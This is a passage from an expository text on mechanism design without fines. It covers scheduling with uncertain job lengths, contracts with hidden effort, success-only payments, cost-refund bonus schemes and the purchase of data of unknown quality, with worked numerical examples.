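Letting players report a full probability distribution for the length of their job does not solve the problem. Feige and Tennenholtz consider jobs with only two possible lengths, the longer at most twice the shorter. They prove that, for some sets of such jobs, the number that could finish grows without limit as the number of players rises, while the number any scheduler can expect to finish stays below a fixed bound, even if it can randomise and interrupt jobs. The loss would disappear if players knew their jobs' exact lengths or always reported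 honestly.

The lack of payments matters here. If the scheduler used a fixed timetable, each player's chance of finishing would depend only on its own job and the time it was given. With ordinary VCG payments, honesty would then be a dominant strategy, and the scheduler would choose the timetable with the most expected completions.

Feige and Tennenholtz study scheduling without payments, and replace the goal of finishing as many jobs as possible with a guarantee for each player. A player's fair share is roughly its chance of finishing if everyone had a job like its own and the scheduler planned well. For example, with ten players and 100 hours, a job that certainly takes 40 hours has a fair share of one quarter, because the machine has time for two and a half such jobs. One of their schedulers makes honesty a dominant strategy and gives every player at least half its fair share. A scheduler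 that ignores reports cannot guarantee any fixed fraction as the number of players grows, so even uncertain reports are useful. But their scheduler sometimes leaves the machine idle while jobs are waiting. They prove that a scheduler that never does this, never interrupts a job to resume it later, and makes honesty a dominant strategy cannot guarantee more than 10/n of the fair share with n players.

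Feige and Tennenholtz also argue that mechanisms should be lenient toward honest mistakes. Harsh punishments for inaccurate reports work well in theory, where rational players never incur them, but may be inappropriate when some error is inevitable. For players who can give only a single estimate, they propose that the expected payoff should be highest for an accurate report, fall steadily as the error grows, and fall equally for errors in either direction. Within these constraints, punishments should be as small as possible. The quadratic scoring rule does much the same for probability reports, since its expected payment falls by the square of the error.

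## Hidden effort, contracts without fines and verified costs

So far, agents in the single-task mechanism have failed only through bad luck. A real contractor might take a job, leave it undone and claim bad luck, and the centre would see only that the task had failed. The mechanism deters this too, but it relies on fines that the centre may be unable to collect. Without fines, the centre has to give up some efficiency. If it can check costs or quality after the work, it needs only small fines or none.

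### Winning the task and skipping the work

Suppose the winner can secretly skip the work, which costs nothing and always leads to failure. Under the single-task contract it owes the fee W*(−i) either way, so the fee has no bearing on its decision. Working costs c and brings in an extra V with probability p, so the agent works whenever pV is at least c. Its expected utility from winning is therefore

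max(pV − c, 0) − W*(−i).

An honest winner always works, because the centre hires it only if pV − c is at least W*(−i), which is never negative. An agent that should have lost cannot gain by lying to win, whether or not it then does the work, because neither pV − c nor zero exceeds W*(−i). The table gives the expected utility of three winners when V = 210.

| Winner | Cost c | Success probability p | Fee | If it works | If it skips the work |
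|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3, honest | 60 | 0.9 | 110 | 19 | −110 |
| Agent 1, after lying | 30 | 0.5 | 129 | −54 | −129 |
| A costlier agent, after lying | 120 | 0.5 | 129 | −144 | −129 |

Only the third agent would skip the work, and rightly so, because its attempt costs 120 and is worth 105. A fixed payment offers no such protection against skipped work. If the centre paid agent 3 a guaranteed 79, the agent would gain 19 by working and 79 by doing nothing.

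Porter and colleagues extend the argument to several independent tasks. Skipping a task has the same effect on welfare as leaving it unassigned, and the centre would already have left it unassigned if that were better.

The same kind of contract also gives an agent the right incentive when it can choose how to do the work. Csóka's *Efficient Teamwork* describes the contract as selling the project to the agent, which pays its bid and then collects whatever the result is worth to the buyer. In one example, an agent can spend 3 for a success probability of 0.6, or 4 for a probability of 0.7, and nobody else can see which it chose. The more expensive method is worthwhile if success is worth more than 10, and an agent that collects the full value of success will choose it in that case. If success is worth 15 but the contract pays only 8 more for success than for failure, the agent will choose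 the cheaper method, because the extra 0.1 probability costs 1 and is worth only 0.8 to it. The more expensive method would have raised welfare by 0.5.

### Decisions made partway through the work

In 2002, Porter and colleagues wrote that all their results still held if agents could fail deliberately. By 2008 they claimed this only for many of their results. They said they could not extend the mechanism for dependent tasks to cover deliberate failure, because an agent that fails at one task may not have to attempt later ones and so can cut its costs by failing.

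A plan to skip certain tasks whatever happens would still be harmless, because the centre could have left those tasks unassigned. But dependent tasks take place in sequence, so an agent may learn something as they proceed and skip a task only when doing so benefits it.

Suppose agent 2 can ship a machine to a port at no cost, but succeeds only half the time. Agent 1 can then carry it to a factory, also at no cost, and finally lay a foundation for it at a cost of 10. Agent 1 never fails at either task, and the installed machine is worth 15. The centre calculates an expected welfare of 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5, because in the model agent 1 lays the foundation even if the machine never arrives. The centre therefore assigns no tasks, and agent 1 earns zero if it reports honestly.

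If agent 1 declares a cost of 5 for the foundation, the centre expects welfare of 2.5 and goes ahead. Agent 1 then waits to see whether the machine arrives, and lays the foundation only if it does. Half the time it receives 15 and spends 10, so it gains 2.5 on average by lying, even though agent 2 is honest. Here the centre could schedule the foundation after the machine's arrival. To do the same in a larger project, it would have to know what each agent might learn, and when.

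In Csóka's mechanism, each agent offers a contract covering everything it might do and learn, and reports what it learns as it works. In the main example, the buyer gets 20 if two tasks both succeed. Agents A and B can each do the first task with certainty. A costs 5, while B costs 6 but can cancel without charge until a certain date. Agents C and D can each do the second task, with a success probability of one half. C spends 2 on average and D spends 3, but D learns its result before B's cancellation date, while C learns its result after.

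A and C are the cheapest pair and bring an expected welfare of 3. B and D bring 4, because B can cancel if D fails. This works only if D reports its result honestly, so D receives 10 if it reports a success, which it must then deliver, and pays 4 if it reports a failure. The difference of 14 equals the value of D's success to the others, which is 20 for the completed project minus the 6 that B then spends. B and D also receive 1 each for raising the amount the buyer can guarantee itself from 3 to 4.

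D gains 7 after a success and loses 5 after a failure, while the buyer keeps 2 in both cases. As in the single-task mechanism, the agent with the uncertain task bears the risk.

### Paying only for success

A centre that knew every agent's type would not need fines. As *Anonymous Contracts* (2026) notes, it could pay an agent c/p for success and nothing for failure. Agent 3 would receive about 66.7 if it succeeded, which on average covers its cost of 60, and the centre would keep the full expected welfare of 129.

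Bollini and colleagues study a centre that cannot see the agents' types or effort and pays the chosen agent only for success. The centre knows how likely each type is, and the agents' types are independent. It wants to maximise its profit, the value of the completed task minus what it pays.

Take one agent with true type θ, cost c and success probability p, and let t stand for the others' types. Write x for the agent's probability of getting the task and α for its payment on success. Both depend on what everyone declares. Individual rationality requires

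x(θ, t) · [α(θ, t) · p − c] ≥ 0 for every θ and t.

The agent decides whether to work after it has seen its contract, so the condition covers every combination of types. Truthfulness has to hold only on average over t:

E[x(θ, t) · (α(θ, t) · p − c)] ≥ E[x(θ′, t) · max(α(θ′, t) · p − c, 0)] for every θ and θ′.

The right side has a maximum because an agent that has lied can skip the work if the payment turns out to be too low. The condition applies Myerson's requirement of honesty and obedience to payments that depend on success.

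An agent's expected utility from a contract can also be written as

α · p − c = p · (α − c/p).

Bollini and colleagues call c/p, the success payment at which effort breaks even, the critical value. Dividing both conditions by p leaves only α, x and c/p, so two types with the same critical value have the same incentives, even if their costs and reliability differ. An agent that costs 10 and succeeds one time in ten behaves like one that costs 100 and never fails, but with V = 210, the first is worth 11 to the centre and the second 110.

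### The price in efficiency

Without fines, the centre cannot give the task to a type more often than to another type with a lower critical value. To see this, let m < m′ be two critical values. Write X and X′ for each type's overall chance of getting the task, and P and P′ for the average success payment, counting it as zero when the agent does not get the task. If neither type gains by imitating the other, then

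P − mX ≥ P′ − mX′ and P′ − m′X′ ≥ P − m′X.

Adding these and cancelling the payments gives (m′ − m)(X − X′) ≥ 0, so X is at least X′.

Efficiency can require the opposite. Suppose agent 2 offers a welfare of 110 and its only competitor is a newcomer that may have agent 1's type or agent 3's.

| Newcomer's type | Critical value c/p | Expected welfare | Should it win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 30, success probability 0.5 | 60 | 75 | no |
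| Cost 60, success probability 0.9 | 66.7 | 129 | yes |

To hire the reliable type, the centre must promise at least 66.7 for success. The unreliable type could then declare a cost of 60 and a success probability of 0.9, do the work and gain 0.5 × 66.7 − 30 = 3.3 on average. The same lie would lose it 35 under the single-task mechanism. A flat payment to every agent could replace the missing fines, but the centre would then pay more than the task is worth.

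The centre must therefore treat the two types alike. If it always hires the newcomer, it loses 35 in welfare when the newcomer is unreliable. If it always hires agent 2, it loses 19 when the newcomer is reliable. Hiring the newcomer gives higher expected welfare only if the probability that the newcomer is reliable is above 35/54, or about 65%.

### The most profitable mechanism for one task

Bollini and colleagues find the best mechanism for the centre by adapting Myerson's theory of profitable auctions. They rank an agent's possible types from the lowest critical value to the highest. Suppose type k has critical value mₖ and occurs with probability μₖ. Its virtual utility is

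φₖ = pₖV − cₖ − (mₖ − mₖ₋₁) · (μ₁p₁ + … + μₖ₋₁pₖ₋₁) / μₖ.

The first part is the expected welfare from hiring this type. The deduction reflects the extra amount the centre must pay other types to include this one. Raising the success payment from mₖ₋₁ to mₖ attracts type k, but the centre also pays more to every type that would have worked for less. The type with the lowest critical value has no deduction.

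If virtual utility never rises as the critical value rises, the centre gives the task to the agent with the highest virtual utility, or to nobody if none is positive. If it sometimes does rise, the centre first averages the virtual utilities of neighbouring types that are in the wrong order, a step Myerson called ironing.

In the example, suppose the newcomer is equally likely to have either type and the centre knows agent 2's type. The unreliable type has a virtual utility of 75. The reliable type has a higher one, 129 − 6.7 × 0.5 = 125.7, even though its critical value is also higher. Ironing replaces both virtual utilities with their average, 100.3. This is below agent 2's 110, so agent 2 gets the task whatever the newcomer declares, and the centre pays it 100 and keeps 110.

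If the newcomer is reliable with a probability of 0.8, the average rises to 117.5. The centre keeps this amount by always hiring the newcomer for a success payment of 66.7. In both cases, the centre does not need the newcomer's declaration.

When both types are equally likely, the single-task mechanism would produce welfare of 119.5, compared with 110 here. But it would leave the centre with only 92.5 on average, because the fee would fall to 75 whenever agent 2 beat an unreliable newcomer. The centre does better without fines here because it aims for profit and already knows agent 2's cost, which the single-task mechanism doesn't use.

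The optimal mechanism has two versions, which give the centre the same profit. In one, an agent's success payment depends only on its own declaration, and honesty is best on average. In the other, the payment depends only on the other agents' declarations and equals the highest critical value of any type with which the winner would still have won. An agent that wins only by lying has a critical value at least this high, so it cannot gain by working, and it earns nothing if it skips the work. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy in this version.

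### How much profit private types can cost

Bollini and colleagues compare this profit with that of a centre that sees everyone's type but still has to pay for effort. With N agents and K possible types for each, the optimal mechanism's profit is at least 1/(NK) of that benchmark.

A simple mechanism achieves this. The centre picks one agent and one of that agent's possible types in advance. It offers the agent that type's critical value as a success payment, and leaves the task undone if the agent's own critical value is higher. The benchmark profit is at most the sum of NK terms, one for each possible type of each agent, so the largest term is at least 1/(NK) of the benchmark. The centre can earn that much by picking the corresponding agent and type.

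With ten agents and eight types each, this guarantees only 1.25% of the benchmark. In some examples, even the best mechanism earns at most 8/(NK) of the benchmark, or 10% here. In these examples, each type after the second is twice as likely as the one before it but brings half the welfare. Whenever the centre raises its payment to attract one more type, it loses as much on the earlier types as it gains from the new one.

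Part of this loss does not come from the ban on fines. All but one of the types in these examples succeed whenever they try and differ only in cost, so the centre could not use a fine for failure to tell them apart. The loss can be much smaller in less extreme cases. In the newcomer example with equally likely types, the centre keeps 110 of a possible 119.5, or 92%, while the general guarantee for two agents with two types each is 25%.

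Asking agents for their types helps the centre mainly because agents compete. With only one agent and one task, an agent that intends to work picks the highest success payment on offer, whatever its type, so a menu of such contracts is no better than a single contract.

Menus can become useful again when there are more possible results than success and failure. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) studies a principal who cannot impose fines and an agent who can choose any probability distribution over levels of output, at a cost that depends on the agent's private type. Liu finds that either a single contract with full incentives at every level of output is optimal, or the best menu leaves some levels out. The menu may give less efficient agents weaker incentives for some high outputs, or more efficient agents weaker incentives for some low ones. This makes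 each contract less attractive to the type it is not meant for, but it also limits what the agents will produce.

### Several tasks and no best mechanism

With several tasks, an agent has a separate critical value for each, and the ranking of its possible types may differ between tasks. Bollini and colleagues give an example in which the centre can always increase its profit slightly, so no mechanism is optimal.

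The example has two agents and two tasks, each worth 1, and each agent can take only one task.

| | Common type (99%) | Rare type (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: cost, success probability | 0.25, 1.0 | 0.01, 0.1 |
| Task 2: cost, success probability | cannot do it | 0.2, 0.1 |

The centre would like an agent of the common type to do task 1 for 0.25. But an agent of the rare type could claim to be common and gain 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.015 on average. The centre can prevent this by rewarding the rare type for admitting what it is. It gives an agent that declares the rare type task 2 with a small probability ε, and promises it a success payment L large enough that

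ε · (0.1 · L − 0.2) = 0.015.

The common type cannot do task 2, so the offer does not tempt it. L is 17 when ε is 1% and 152 when ε is 0.1%. Task 2 is worth only 1, so the centre loses money whenever it assigns that task. Its average loss for each rare type that receives this offer is 0.015 + 0.1ε, which shrinks as ε falls. But at ε = 0 the reward disappears and the rare type lies again. The centre can therefore always do better by making the assignment rarer and the payment larger.

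The centre can earn at most about 0.743 if it never assigns task 2, but with the rare assignments it earns at least 0.749 once ε is small enough. For any fixed number of agents, Bollini and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the limit. The resulting contracts may still promise a payment many times the task's value.

### Refunding costs and sharing the result

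The centre has more options if it can find out what the work actually cost. Porter and colleagues propose a compensation-and-bonus mechanism for this case, adapted from an earlier one by Nisan and Ronen that did not allow for failures. The centre chooses the assignment with the highest declared expected welfare, as before. After the work, it pays agent i

agent i's actual cost + χᵢ · (value of the completed tasks − all agents' actual costs),

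where χᵢ is a small positive share fixed in advance. The refund cancels the agent's cost, so its utility is just its share of the realised welfare. As in Ex-Post-MultipleTask, it therefore does best by being honest if the other agents are honest.

The table shows the utilities in the running example when each of the three agents has a share of 5%.

| | Agent 3 succeeds (probability 0.9) | Agent 3 fails (probability 0.1) | Average |
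|---|---|---|---|
| Realised welfare | 150 | −60 | 129 |
| Each agent | 7.5 | −3 | 6.45 |
| Centre | 127.5 | −51 | 109.65 |

Agent 3 can lose only 3 instead of 170. The centre keeps almost the same amount on average as the 110 it gets from the single-task mechanism, but now bears most of the risk. Agents 1 and 2 share in the result although they do no work, and they lose 3 each if agent 3 fails.

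The mechanism is truthful, individually rational and efficient, and gives the centre a non-negative expected utility, even when tasks depend on each other and the centre values them in combination. These guarantees hold in an ex post equilibrium, but honesty is not a dominant strategy, because if agent 1 lied to get the task, agent 3 could gain by exaggerating enough to win it back.

By making the shares smaller, the centre can bring its profit arbitrarily close to the full expected welfare. On the job that needed two agents and was worth 3, the centre lost 3 under MultipleTask but keeps 2.7 with 5% shares. In the parcel network, its average result improves from a loss of 2.5 to a gain of 3.15. If the parcel never arrives, the agent waiting for it loses 0.05 instead of 2.

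The drawback is that agents have less reason to be honest. If agent 1 wins the task by lying, it bears only 5% of the resulting loss of welfare, so its penalty falls from 54 under the single-task mechanism to 2.7. If winning the job were worth 3 to it as advertising, it would lie. With shares of 0.1%, the centre would keep about 128.6 on average, but agent 1 would lose only 0.054 by lying.

Refunds also weaken an agent's incentive to keep costs down. Under the single-task contract, an agent that spends 10 more than necessary loses 10. With a refund and a 5% share, it loses 0.5, so it might well buy better equipment than the job needs.

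Porter and colleagues suggest subtracting W*(−i) from the realised welfare before calculating agent i's bonus. Agent 3 then gains 2 or loses 8.5, one twentieth of its results under the single-task mechanism. Agents without a task receive zero only on average, although Porter and colleagues say their payment is zero. Agent 1, for example, would receive 1.05 if agent 3 succeeded and pay 9.45 if agent 3 failed. For a single task, the centre can instead pay the losers nothing. The winner's expected utility is then χᵢ · (pV − c − W*(−i)), which does not depend on anyone else's true type, so honesty becomes a dominant strategy again. The centre keeps 128.05 on average.

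### Checking declared quality after delivery

Some buyers can check quality more easily than cost. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) studies a buyer that needs data to estimate a quantity, such as how often a program's image labels match the ones people would give. Each seller privately knows its cost per sample and how noisy its data are. For instance, a seller may pass off labels from people who tend to agree with each other as independent opinions.

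Let s² be the variance of a seller's data, so that n samples give an average squared error of s²/n. The buyer wants to minimise β · s²/n plus what it pays, where β is the weight it puts on accuracy. Each seller's score is its price per sample times its declared variance, which is the price of a unit of information. The seller with the lowest score wins. If the winner declared a variance of ŝ² and the second-lowest score is S, the buyer pays the winner S/ŝ² per sample and buys √β · ŝ²/√S samples.

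The winner's total payment is √(βS), whatever variance it declares. But if it declares a lower variance, it has to supply fewer samples, so it gains by exaggerating the quality of its data. Suppose β = 10,000 and S = 16, and the winner's true variance is 4 and its cost per sample is 2.

| Declared variance | Samples | Total payment | Seller's cost | Seller's profit | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
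| 4 (true) | 100 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 0.08 |

The buyer therefore estimates the variance from the delivered data and cancels the contract if the estimate exceeds the declared variance. The seller then receives nothing but has already paid to produce the data. With a perfect check, the lie in the table would lose the seller 100 instead of raising its profit to 300. Hu and colleagues prove that honesty about both cost and quality is then a dominant strategy.

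A real check is noisy because it relies on a limited sample. If the buyer just compares the estimated variance with the declared one, an honest seller fails the check about half the time. In the example, the seller's average payment would fall to 200, which just covers its cost. A more lenient test that rejects honest sellers 5% of the time would leave the seller with an average profit of 180.

Even with a noisy test, each seller has a nearly honest report that is close to its best choice, whatever the other sellers declare. In this report, the seller declares a variance slightly higher than the true one, to reduce the risk of failing, and asks for a slightly higher price, to cover the remaining risk of not being paid. Hu and colleagues show that this report gives the seller a non-negative expected utility once the buyer purchases enough data, provided that the seller's cost and variance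 are not too close to the highest values allowed. Both distortions and the buyer's extra loss from the noisy test disappear as the number of samples grows. However, the seller has to trust the buyer to run the test honestly. In the main version of the model, the buyer keeps the data even when it cancels the contract, so it would gain by rejecting good data.

The buyer never fines anyone, so a seller can lose at most the cost of producing the data. This works because a large delivery provides much more evidence about its quality than a single attempt at a task provides about p. Suppose a contractor declares a success probability of 0.9, and the centre pays only if the task succeeds. The contractor would get paid 90% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if the real probability were 0.8. If the job were 100 separate tasks, and the centre paid only if at least 85 succeeded,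 the honest contractor would get paid about 96% of the time and the exaggerating one about 13%.
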